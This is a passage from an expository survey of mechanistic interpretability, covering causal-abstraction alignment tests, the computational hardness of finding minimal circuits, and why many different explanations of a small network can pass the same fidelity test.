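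The third test is less convincing. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to find where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its country. The IIA on new cities was only 14.3%. One bucket contained mostly English-speaking cities and another mostly Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. Li and colleagues infer that the alignment captures a few major languages but not language in general. However, swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so a location that the model doesn't use would also pass this test and produce one bucket per language. The 2021 study partly guarded against this by requiring each clique to contain at least one swap that should change the answer.

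Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a task and an initial hypothesis, and that they mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. With several interacting variables, large buckets with a high IIA may be hard to find.

### Learning the hypothesis itself

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, 2026) try to learn the high-level variables without an initial hypothesis. One of their reasons is that nobody can propose a good algorithm for a network that solves a problem people don't understand, such as protein folding.

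They assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. Suppose that neuron 1 influences neurons 4 and 5, neuron 2 influences 4, 5 and 6, and neuron 3 influences 5 and 6. Two factors can account for all seven links. Factor Z1 takes input from neurons 1 and 2 and passes it to 4 and 5, while Z2 takes input from 2 and 3 and passes it to 5 and 6. The result is a factor graph, in which every arrow runs from a neuron to a factor or from a factor to a neuron. In matrix form:

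A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

Here A records which neurons influence which, Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor feeds. The symbol ◇ means that neuron i influences neuron j if at least one factor connects them. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, so "low-rank" means a few factors are enough.

Saulus and colleagues prove that if a system has this structure, the factors form a causal abstraction of it. Fixing a neuron in the detailed system usually changes the function that computes a factor, rather than fixing the factor itself, and the high-level model changes in the corresponding way.

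A table of influences may have several factorisations, so they add an anchor assumption. Every factor must have at least one neuron that feeds only that factor and at least one that receives input only from it. In the example, neurons 1 and 4 are anchors for Z1, and 3 and 6 are anchors for Z2. Nobody needs to know the anchors in advance. Neuron 1 influences {4, 5} and neuron 3 influences {5, 6}, and neither set contains another neuron's set. Neuron 2 influences {4, 5, 6}, which contains both, so it can't be an anchor. The smallest sets therefore show which neurons each factor feeds, and the same reasoning in reverse shows which neurons feed each factor. Under this assumption, the factorisation with the fewest factors is unique, apart from the factors' names.

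The factors' values are only partly determined, because any reversible recoding of them works equally well if the later mechanisms undo it. If the functions that compute the factors are linear, only the scale and zero point can vary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The algorithm learns the graph and the mechanisms together by gradient descent. It maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded activations, while ruling out cycles, requiring anchors and limiting the number of links. The model's simplicity depends on the limit on links and on the number of factors, which the user has to choose. Saulus and colleagues don't yet know how the method behaves when that number is wrong.

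In simulations with known factors, they trained 60 models for each generated graph and kept the one that best fitted held-out data while meeting the constraints. They matched the learned factors to the true ones and measured the correlation between them, where 1 is perfect. The correlation averaged 0.83 across 13 set-ups in which linear recovery was possible in theory. In six of these set-ups, the averages ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 for random mixtures of the true factors. The method usually did better than this baseline, but in one set-up it scored 0.73 against 0.68, a difference well within the variation between graphs. When all the mechanisms were nonlinear, the correlation fell to 0.63. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64.

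They then trained five small networks to decide whether a number up to one million is divisible by 6. Each had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the algorithm looked for three factors among the 96 activations. A person might check divisibility by 2 and by 3 and combine the results. One learned factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On the nonlinear measure, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 but only 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The networks may not check divisibility by 3 as a person would, or the algorithm may have missed the variable, which is why Saulus and colleagues say that a low match is hard to interpret.

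The assumption also holds at best approximately here. In a fully connected network, every neuron can influence every neuron in the next layer, and three numbers are unlikely to capture all of this influence.

More importantly, these scores are correlations. Like the probes in BERT, they show that the activations contain information about divisibility by 2, but not that the network uses it as the learned model describes. Testing that would require changing a factor inside the network and checking the network's answer, which Saulus and colleagues leave for future work. They also had to compare the factors with a list of concepts they wrote themselves, and for a protein-folding network, nobody may know which concepts to list.

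## How hard it is to find the simplest faithful explanation

Most of the searches described so far may miss the smallest explanation, partly because there are so many candidates. A network with n components has 2^n possible circuits, one for each subset of its components. For n = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second. Even the 34 neurons in Hadad and colleagues' MNIST network have 17 billion subsets. Their search took about 18 seconds per neuron for its proofs, and checking every subset at that rate would take almost 10,000 years.

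A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. A road map contains an enormous number of routes, yet navigation software finds the shortest one almost instantly. Similarly, sorting the features of an additive model gives its smallest explanation. To show that a search is hard, we have to rule out fast methods like these.

### Finding cliques with circuits

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would yield efficient algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none known. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. A typical hardness proof shows that an efficient algorithm for a new problem would yield one for a problem already known to be NP-hard.

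Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, do this for circuits using cliques, groups in which everyone knows everyone else. They build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and one output neuron. When the input is 1, every person's neuron fires. A pair's neuron fires only if both members' neurons fire. To look for a clique of three, they set the output neuron to output "yes" if at least three pair neurons fire.

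Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal all know one another, and Dee knows only Cal. A network representing this group has ten neurons: one input, four people, four pairs and one output. A circuit that gives the same "yes" output as the network needs the input, the output, three pair neurons and a neuron for every person in those pairs. The three pairs among Ann, Ben and Cal involve only three people, so that circuit has eight neurons. If the four people instead knew each other in a ring, any three pairs would involve all four people, and the smallest circuit would have nine neurons. An eight-neuron circuit therefore exists exactly when three people all know one another. Finding large cliques, or sets of people who all know one another, is NP-hard in large groups, so finding the smallest circuit must be too, even if the circuit only has to match the network on one input.

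Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, because even checking one candidate can require a search for an input where it fails. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers believe such problems would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

### Small circuits and approximate answers

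Even small circuits are hard to find by trying every possibility. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 neurons out of 1,000, and the number of choices grows roughly as n^k for circuits of k neurons in a network of n. Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP, that no algorithm can have a running time that grows with the same fixed power of n for every k, even if the time also increases steeply with k. Their clique network always has four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 0 or 1, so keeping these quantities small doesn't help. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, but only because it limits the number of subsets to try.

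Users might also accept a circuit that is somewhat larger than necessary. For some queries, no efficient algorithm can promise even this. One example is finding the smallest blocking set, which the table below lists as a necessary circuit. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set at most twice as large as the smallest, or even at most a hundred times as large. Adolfi and colleagues also prove limits on approximation for several of the other queries:

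| Query | What the search looks for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, one input | fewest neurons that give the network's output by themselves | NP-complete |
| Sufficient circuit, all inputs | the same, for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary circuit | fewest neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Ablation | fewest neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-hard |
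| Clamping | fewest neurons that change the output when fixed at a given value | NP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | a sufficient circuit that fails without one particular neuron | efficient |
| Gnostic neurons | neurons that are active on all of one set of inputs and none of another | efficient |

A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution is easy to check. Gnostic neurons are easy to find because a program can record every neuron's activation on every listed input.

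### Binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the binary search described earlier always finds a quasi-minimal circuit, whatever order it removes the neurons in. The full network passes the fidelity test, and they assume that the empty circuit fails. A circuit that passes must therefore come just before one that fails somewhere in the sequence of shrinking circuits.

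The algorithm tests the circuit halfway along the sequence. If it passes, the search continues in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. The remaining part always starts with a circuit that passes and ends with one that fails. With eight neurons, for example, the circuit might pass with the first four removed, fail with the first six removed and pass with the first five removed. The algorithm then returns the last three neurons and reports that also removing the sixth would break the circuit.

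Each test halves what is left, so searching n components takes about log₂ n tests. The 32,000 edges that ACDC examined in GPT-2 Small would take about 15 tests, compared with 32,000 for one pass of greedy deletion. The method also works if the results switch between pass and fail many times along the sequence, because it only has to find one switch.

But the circuit may be nearly as large as the network. If the second of 1,000 neurons is essential and the rest do nothing, the search removes only the first and returns the other 999. The guarantee concerns one neuron and doesn't limit the circuit's size, so in practice the result depends heavily on the order in which the search tries the neurons.

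### Simpler models

The type of model also affects how hard it is to explain. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types of classifier with yes-or-no inputs: linear classifiers, neural networks with hidden layers, and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
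|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | efficient | efficient | NP-complete |
| What is its smallest sufficient explanation? | NP-complete | efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set of features sufficient? | efficient | efficient | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, but its "no" answers, rather than its "yes" answers, are easy to check, in this case with a counterexample. The class #P contains counting problems, and most researchers believe the hardest of these are harder than anything in Σ₂ᵖ.

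For simpler models, the difficulty depends on the model's structure. We can find the smallest change that flips a decision tree's answer by counting, for each leaf with the opposite answer, how many of its conditions the input violates. A sufficient explanation has to rule out all of these leaves, so choosing the fewest features is a covering problem. Linear classifiers are simple additive models, so sorting their features is enough.

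Barceló and colleagues conclude that their results support the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. They also prove a result suggesting that shallow networks are easier to interpret than deep ones. Whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. They acknowledge that computational complexity differs from difficulty for a human reader. A short decision tree is easy to read even though finding the smallest explanation for large trees is NP-complete.

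### Proving that an input is unnecessary

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026), a preprint from March, studies whether an input can be removed from a system without changing any of its decisions. In one example, a controller has two hazard sensors and six diagnostic sensors. It brakes when the hazard sensors read 00, steers at 01, and continues at 10 or 11. The diagnostic sensors never affect the decision, so they can be removed. The second hazard sensor can't be, because without it no rule could distinguish 00, when the controller should brake, from 01, when it should steer.

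If every combination of inputs can occur, the smallest set of inputs to keep is unique and consists of those that can change the decision when they alone change. This removes the need to search through subsets, but checking whether a single input belongs to the set is coNP-complete when a compact program computes the system's decisions. If some combinations never occur, the search also has to choose between alternative sets. For example, if the two hazard sensors always give the same reading, keeping either one is enough. Finding a set within a given size limit is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

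The difficulty also depends on how the system is described. If a table lists every possible state, an efficient algorithm can get within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set. But a table for 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion rows, so even an efficient algorithm may take a long time. If the description is compact, efficient algorithms can guarantee little of use unless P = NP. Simas proves that, under this condition, the guaranteed factor for a description of length Λ cannot grow more slowly than Λ/log Λ.

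Simas also tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose input was 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Keeping 11 blocks preserved its predictions on all 510 distinct held-out inputs, but preserving them on all 4.3 billion possible inputs required keeping 15. For each of the four extra blocks, he found two inputs that differ only in that block but get different predictions.

He didn't need to run the classifier 4.3 billion times because it was a decision tree, and each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs with the same prediction. Removing a block is unsafe if two boxes with different predictions overlap on all the remaining blocks. But most of the 4.3 billion inputs probably don't look like digits, so 11 blocks might be the more useful answer for someone who will only use the classifier on real handwriting.

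### When greedy search has a guarantee

Greedy search does have a guarantee for some of these problems. In set cover, the task is to cover a list of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. The problem is NP-hard, but repeatedly choosing the set that covers the most uncovered elements never uses more than H(k) times the smallest number of sets. Here k is the size of the largest set, and

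H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

This sum grows about as fast as the natural logarithm of k. It is about 2.1 for k = 4 and 7.5 for k = 1,000.

To see why the bound holds, let each set that greedy search chooses have weight 1, divided equally among the elements it newly covers. Let S be a set in the best solution. While j elements of S are still uncovered, choosing S would cover all j, so greedy search chooses a set that covers at least j new elements, and each receives a weight of at most 1/j. In the order they are covered, the elements of S therefore receive at most 1/k, 1/(k − 1) and so on up to 1, or H(k) in total. Every element belongs to some set in the best solution, so the total weight, which equals the number of sets greedy search chooses, is at most H(k) times the number of sets in the best solution.

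This bound doesn't automatically apply to the similar cover in Fanoos, where a box can need several predicates, one for each open variable. If each predicate mentions only one variable, we can treat each pair of a box and a variable as an element, and the first cover is ordinary greedy set cover. But if predicates mention several variables, the score μ no longer equals the number of newly covered elements. For example, a predicate that closes three variables in one box scores 1, while one that closes a single variable in each of two boxes scores 2.

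The second cover can also be far from the smallest, because it only uses predicates from the first. Suppose there are 100 boxes, each with its own tight predicate, and a broader predicate that is true of them all. The broad predicate is not a candidate in the first cover, so the second cover can't use it, and the answer has 100 predicates where one would be enough. Even a bound on the number of distinct predicates wouldn't limit the number of lines a user has to read.

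### Searching over simplified planning models

The set-cover bound does apply to a method for explaining plans. *Hierarchical Expertise Level Modeling for User Specific Contrastive Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) considers a user who asks why a robot didn't follow a different plan. The robot uses a symbolic planner, which works from an explicit list of actions, their preconditions and effects. Although the planner is not learned, explaining its plans also involves searching for a short description at the right level of detail.

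In their example, a rover on Mars plans to visit its lander before sampling a rock. An operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the rover can recharge at the lander. The operator doesn't know about the battery, so her plan works in her simplified model of the task.

The method builds a simplified model by deleting some facts from every precondition and effect. Deleting facts makes more plans possible and never rules out one that really works, so the simplified model is an over-approximation. The possible models form a lattice in which neighbours differ by one fact, with the rover's full model at the bottom. Twelve deletable facts give up to 4,096 models.

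The operator's model is unknown, but her plan must work in it. The search therefore starts from the most abstract models in which the plan works and looks for facts that, when restored, make the plan fail. These facts also make it fail in every more detailed model, so the explanation works whichever model in the lattice the operator has. In the rover example, restoring the fact about a battery level above 75% is enough. An engineer might propose recharging from solar cells on the way, and would need to know that the solar panels aren't active.

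When there are several alternative plans to refute, finding the smallest explanation is NP-complete, because the problem includes set cover as a special case. The plans are the elements, and each fact covers the plans it refutes. Greedy search repeatedly picks the fact that requires the fewest changes to the user's model per newly refuted plan. Sreedharan and colleagues give its approximation factor as ln k, where k is the most plans that one fact can refute. This can't be quite right, since for k = 1 the factor would be 0, implying an explanation that requires no changes, but the standard factor H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k applies.

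The bound holds because facts don't interact. A fact refutes a plan by revealing a precondition or goal that the plan doesn't meet, regardless of which other facts the user knows. Two facts together therefore refute exactly the plans that at least one of them refutes alone. Circuits don't have this property because neurons can cancel one another, as they do in the earlier XOR network.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems from each of five standard planning domains. They randomly chose half of each domain's predicates as possible gaps in the user's knowledge. With four plans to refute, the averages were:

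| Domain | Predicates | Optimal cost | Greedy cost | Optimal time | Greedy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 7 | 17.19 | 18.45 | 25.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Rover | 12 | 10.87 | 11.42 | 203.8 s | 49.3 s |
| Satellite | 4 | 43.27 | 43.88 | 18.7 s | 5.9 s |
| Woodworking | 7 | 28.62 | 30.41 | 24.7 s | 12.1 s |
| Sokoban | 3 | 136.41 | 141.93 | 8.8 s | 5.2 s |

The greedy explanations had costs 1% to 7% above the optimum and took 40% to 76% less time to find. Explaining every missing fact about the rover would have had a cost of 193, so both methods left out most of the detail. Greedy search was slower in three of the five domains when there was only one plan to refute, because of its initial calculations. These problems are small, though, since three predicates have only eight subsets. With four plans, greedy search is already guaranteed to stay within about twice the optimal cost.

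The later *Using state abstractions to compute personalized contrastive explanations for AI agent behavior* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2021) also covers alternative plans that work but cost more than the robot's. Suppose the robot's plan costs 10 and the user believes hers costs 6. If two missing facts each add 3, either one alone raises the cost of her plan only to 9, but together they raise it to 12. Because facts can interact in this way, the greedy guarantee no longer holds, and the method needs a more exhaustive search.

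Sreedharan and colleagues also had 28 students play a puzzle game whose rules they had to work out. The game gave an explanation whenever a student tried an invalid move. Students who saw simplified explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for those who saw the full model, and reported less mental effort. The groups were small. The game also simplified its explanations around a randomly chosen failed precondition instead of searching for the best level, so the study is better evidence for simplification in general than for this search.

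Both versions need the planner's explicit model. The 2018 paper lists support for simulators as future work. A simulator can show whether the user's plan fails, but it doesn't list preconditions, so the method would need another way to find which missing fact causes the failure.

### From the worst case to practice

A hardness theorem shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some cases, but trained networks may not be among those cases, an objection that Adolfi and colleagues discuss. Deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, yet modern solvers often handle very large formulas. Greedy methods such as ACDC do find circuits, and trained networks may have helpful structure that the clique network lacks. For example, if a network computes the same thing in several places, it has more sufficient circuits, and a heuristic may find one more easily.

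Estimating an answer is sometimes much easier than computing it exactly. Counting how many inputs get a "yes" when some features are fixed is #P-complete for neural networks, and this count determines an anchor's precision when the other features are random and independent. But users rarely need the exact count, and about 740 random samples are enough to estimate the precision to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, no matter how many features there are.

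There is no equally general shortcut for finding small explanations, and the performance of greedy search varies a lot. In Koriche and Bounia's experiments, it usually found the best features for networks trained on real data but nearly always failed on hidden parities. With additive models, it was almost optimal on one credit dataset but kept about four times as many features as necessary on the breast cancer data. One could not have predicted both results from either the theorems or the successes on other tasks.

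Researchers can make these comparisons only where they can compute the true optimum, which mostly means in small or specially structured models. ACDC found a 68-edge circuit in GPT-2 Small, for example, but nobody knows whether the smallest equally faithful circuit has 60 edges or 10.

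## When several explanations pass the same test

Even a search that checked every candidate might leave several explanations, because quite different ones can pass the same fidelity test. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often this happens by training networks small enough for a computer to list and test most of the possible explanations. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria.

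### Counting the explanations of a small network

The paper's main example is a network that computes A XOR B from two yes-or-no inputs. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation has to state which logic gates lead from the inputs to the answer and which neurons compute them.

Méloux and colleagues compared two strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network, deleting everything outside it, and kept the circuits that made no errors. For each neuron in a circuit, they then looked for logic gates that fit its activations. A gate fits if some threshold separates the activations where the gate gives 1 from those where it gives 0. "What-then-where" fixes an algorithm and then looks for neurons that hold its intermediate values. They counted a match only if its IIA, or agreement under swaps, was 100%.

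With where-then-what, 85 circuits passed. They had 45,543 interpretations in total, or about 536 each. For what-then-where, the researchers tried two algorithms:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Both passed, with 159 different placements between them.

A small network of yes-or-no neurons can implement two algorithms at once. Suppose the first layer computes p = A OR B, q = NOT (A AND B), and a copy of A. The second layer computes u = p AND q AND A, and v = p AND q AND NOT A. The output is u OR v. This always equals p AND q, whatever the copy of A holds, so "A or B, but not both" correctly predicts the result of every swap of p or q. On ordinary inputs, u is true when only A is true, and v is true when only B is. "Only A, or only B" therefore correctly predicts the result of every swap of u or v. Each algorithm describes one layer and leaves out the other. Méloux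 and colleagues would count the two as incompatible because their intermediate steps differ, but a longer description could include both.

Some explanations differ even less. In another XOR network, a single circuit had 24 interpretations. Two of these differ only in the gate they assign to the output neuron, which receives r ("A equals B") and s ("A and B are not both true"). The gate is NOT r in one and s AND NOT r in the other. These gates disagree only when r and s are both false, which no input can cause, since A and B can't be different and both true. An experimenter could find out which gate is right by forcing both neurons to "false", but not by recording activations on real inputs. In the same network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas for XOR passed, with 12 placements, and all four are ways of writing "A or B, but not both".

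### Network size and training

Larger networks had far more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers are probably higher, because in these experiments the search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

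Changing how networks were trained changed the number of explanations but did not make them unique. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed. Even untrained networks that computed a gate by chance had several explanations.

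Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a faithful circuit for the whole network. Many of the circuits probably contain smaller ones from the same set, so someone who wants only the smallest could ignore most of them. The experiment still suggests that networks with more than two inputs can also have many faithful circuits, but it doesn't show how common this is in language models.

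### Alignments that can match anything

The tests so far required each intermediate value to sit in particular neurons. DAS rotates a layer's activations before each swap, so a value can be spread across many neurons. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map can replace the rotation, almost any algorithm that solves a task matches almost any network that solves it.

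The proof assumes that the network solves the task and that its possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish any two inputs, and that every possible output can be reached from some activation in each layer. Finally, it assumes the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, this happens because a layer with full information about the input lets the map compute any variable the algorithm needs. Swapping that variable usually creates a combination of values that no real input produces. The map can send this combination back to any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map alone can then produce a perfect IIA, so the score gives no information about the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

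Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. They repeated the equality task from the original DAS study. With rotations, the match to the algorithm that computes two equalities was much worse in the third layer than in the first. With a flexible nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the experiment no longer indicated where the network stores the equalities. The most flexible maps reached an IIA above 80% even on untrained networks.

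They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the names task with Mary and John. The hypothesised variable was the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while the IIA for a rotation rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

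Two results limit the objection. In the equality task, IIA stayed near 50% with every map for the hypothesis that the network stores the first object's identity. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small to find the match, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. In the names task, IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. A flexible map may therefore memorise particular names instead of finding a general variable, and testing on new inputs can reveal this.

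### Restricting the map

One response is to forbid flexible maps. Geiger and colleagues, in their philosophical account of computational explanation, define "implements" only relative to a chosen class of maps. They base this choice on the explanation's purpose, especially prediction and generalisation. They also report that, as of 2025, nobody had found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do store sequences this way. Allowing only linear maps is therefore a reasonable bet for language models, but it could miss variables that are stored nonlinearly. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes restricting the hypotheses instead, by taking them from linguistic theory. For example, one could look for a feature that encodes vowel harmony.

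Geiger and colleagues give an example of how much a map can change. A circuit computes d1, whether the first pair of objects matches, and d2, whether both pairs match or both don't. The output copies d2, and d1 affects nothing. We can reversibly replace d2 with e, which is true when d1 and d2 agree, or equivalently, when the second pair matches. In the new variables, the circuit seems to check each pair for a match and then compare the results.

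Suppose both pairs match, so the output is "yes". We then copy in "the first pair doesn't match" while holding e fixed, which requires changing d2 as well, so the output becomes "no", as the two-equalities algorithm predicts. Changing d1 alone in the original circuit would not have changed the output. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would really want to say that this circuit implements the algorithm.

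Linear maps can create the same illusion, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a language model has one direction g that separates male subjects (−1) from female ones (+1), and another direction n that makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. A linear map can use g and n − g as its coordinates. In a sentence about one man, g and n are both −1, so n − g is 0. If we copy in g = +1 from a sentence about a woman and keep n − g at 0, n becomes +1 and the verb becomes plural. The model then appears to use the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, though it doesn't.

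They found this kind of map for the language model Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates. Their other example is more worrying, because nobody would seriously propose the rule in the first. A benchmark had suggested that Llama-3.1-8B might use a "carry the one" variable when adding two-digit numbers, and the same type of map found two dimensions where swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random ones left it at about 99.1%. This is good evidence that the model's addition doesn't depend on the variable, though it doesn't prove that the model never uses it, because the model may partly compensate for a missing component.

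### Whether simplicity can choose

When several explanations pass, a natural choice is the simplest. One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write an explanation down. If a language has V symbols and we encode them all with equal length, each symbol takes log₂ V bits.

The two XOR algorithms show how this works. Writing each operator before its inputs makes brackets unnecessary. "A or B, but not both" becomes AND OR A B NOT AND A B, which has eight symbols. "Only A, or only B" becomes OR AND A NOT B AND B NOT A, which has nine. Now suppose the reader already has words for "only A" and "only B". The nine symbols shrink to three, OR onlyA onlyB, while the other formula gains nothing from the new words:

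| Vocabulary | "A or B, but not both" | "Only A, or only B" |
|---|---|---|
| AND, OR, NOT, A, B | 8 symbols, 18.6 bits | 9 symbols, 20.9 bits |
| the same plus onlyA, onlyB | 8 symbols, 22.5 bits | 3 symbols, 8.4 bits |

Both formulas are right on every input under either vocabulary, but they swap places.

We could count the new words toward the length of the explanation. If each adds five symbols, one for its name and four for its definition, the formula that uses them grows to 13 symbols, and "A or B, but not both" is again shorter. If the reader needs the same words for three such explanations, the total is 19 symbols with the new words and 24 without them, so the words are worth learning. Which explanation is shorter therefore depends on what the reader knows and what else needs explaining.

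Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, build this dependence into their definition of conciseness, which is description length relative to a background theory. They distinguish it from parsimony, the number of entities an explanation posits, and from Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. The two XOR formulas each have two intermediate variables, so they tie on parsimony if we count those variables as the entities. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity is enough to choose between explanations, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

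Simplicity helps more against flexible alignments if we count the complexity of the map as well as the algorithm's. An eight-layer nonlinear map takes a long description, so an explanation that needs one isn't simple, even if its algorithm is. In the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps eventually matched the algorithm perfectly as training progressed, so the complexity of the map needed seems to reflect something about the model. But researchers still have to decide how much extra IIA justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same question was never settled for probes.

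### Other virtues of an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They begin with two research groups that had explained the same model with inconsistent mechanisms, when nobody had a systematic way to choose between them. Their list draws on several traditions in the philosophy of science and also includes accuracy on known data, consistency, falsifiability, appeal to general laws, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that the explainer hadn't seen.

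One less familiar virtue is co-explanation, which measures how well an explanation accounts for observations together beyond how well it accounts for each separately:

co-explanation = log [P(all the data) / product of P(each data point)]

All the probabilities here assume that the explanation is true. Suppose an explanation implies that two neurons always agree, and each is on half the time. The probability that both are on is then 1/2, whereas multiplying their individual probabilities would give 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the explanation scores one bit.

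Another virtue is being hard to vary. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves log accuracy(E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. Adding an exception to fix a failed prediction raises accuracy, but it also raises k. If log accuracy rises more than k does, the original explanation wasn't hard to vary. This test is useful against patched-up explanations, but it again depends on vocabulary, because k does.

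Both algorithms for the XOR network are perfectly accurate, so researchers can't use accuracy to choose between them. Fruitfulness is more promising, since explanations that fit the same data may predict different results for a new intervention. The list doesn't specify how to weigh the virtues against each other, so researchers could agree on every score and still prefer different explanations.

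### One explanation or several

Whether this matters depends on what an explanation is for. If the aim is to find the mechanism a network uses, two explanations that assign different causal roles to the same neuron can't both be right. Méloux and colleagues note that papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one, and that people generally prefer a single coherent explanation. On this view, a criterion that accepts thousands of incompatible explanations is too weak.

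The pragmatic view is that several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Wu and colleagues argued similarly in an earlier dispute, when they defended explanations from DAS against the charge of exploiting normally inactive parts of a network. One of their arguments was that such explanations can still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

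Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, make the pragmatic standard precise. They allow several models to remain, provided that all of them agree on every intervention up to a stated cost, which depends on how many variables the intervention changes. Their method starts with every candidate that fits the observations and looks for an intervention within this limit on which two candidates disagree. It performs this intervention on the real system, discards the candidates that predicted the result wrongly, and repeats until the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, the remaining ones must also agree with it on all of these interventions.

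One such experiment, setting r and s to "false", would be enough to distinguish the two gates for the XOR output neuron. In general, if candidates fall into C groups with different predictions and each experiment has a yes-or-no result, the worst case requires at least log₂ C experiments. If all 45,543 interpretations of the first XOR network made different predictions, the worst case would require at least 16. Choosing the experiments is harder. Deciding whether a suitable one exists within the available resources is NP-complete in general, but tractable when each intervention changes only a few variables.

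Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on images of three handwritten digits in which the hue of the ink always tracked the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, as did hue-based labels. The method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify what a network responds to, and every certificate was correct when the true model was among the candidates.

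That condition can fail without warning. In some networks, the computation bypassed a unit that all the candidate explanations relied on, which could invalidate the certificates for interventions on that unit. Twenty extra random interventions missed 31% of the invalid certificates.

Agreement also means little if each explanation defines its own interventions. In the circuit where d1 affects nothing, the two-equalities algorithm passes because the map changes d2 whenever it swaps the first equality. If the list of interventions includes setting d1 directly, the algorithm fails because it predicts an output change that doesn't occur.

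## How to check an explanation that a search has selected

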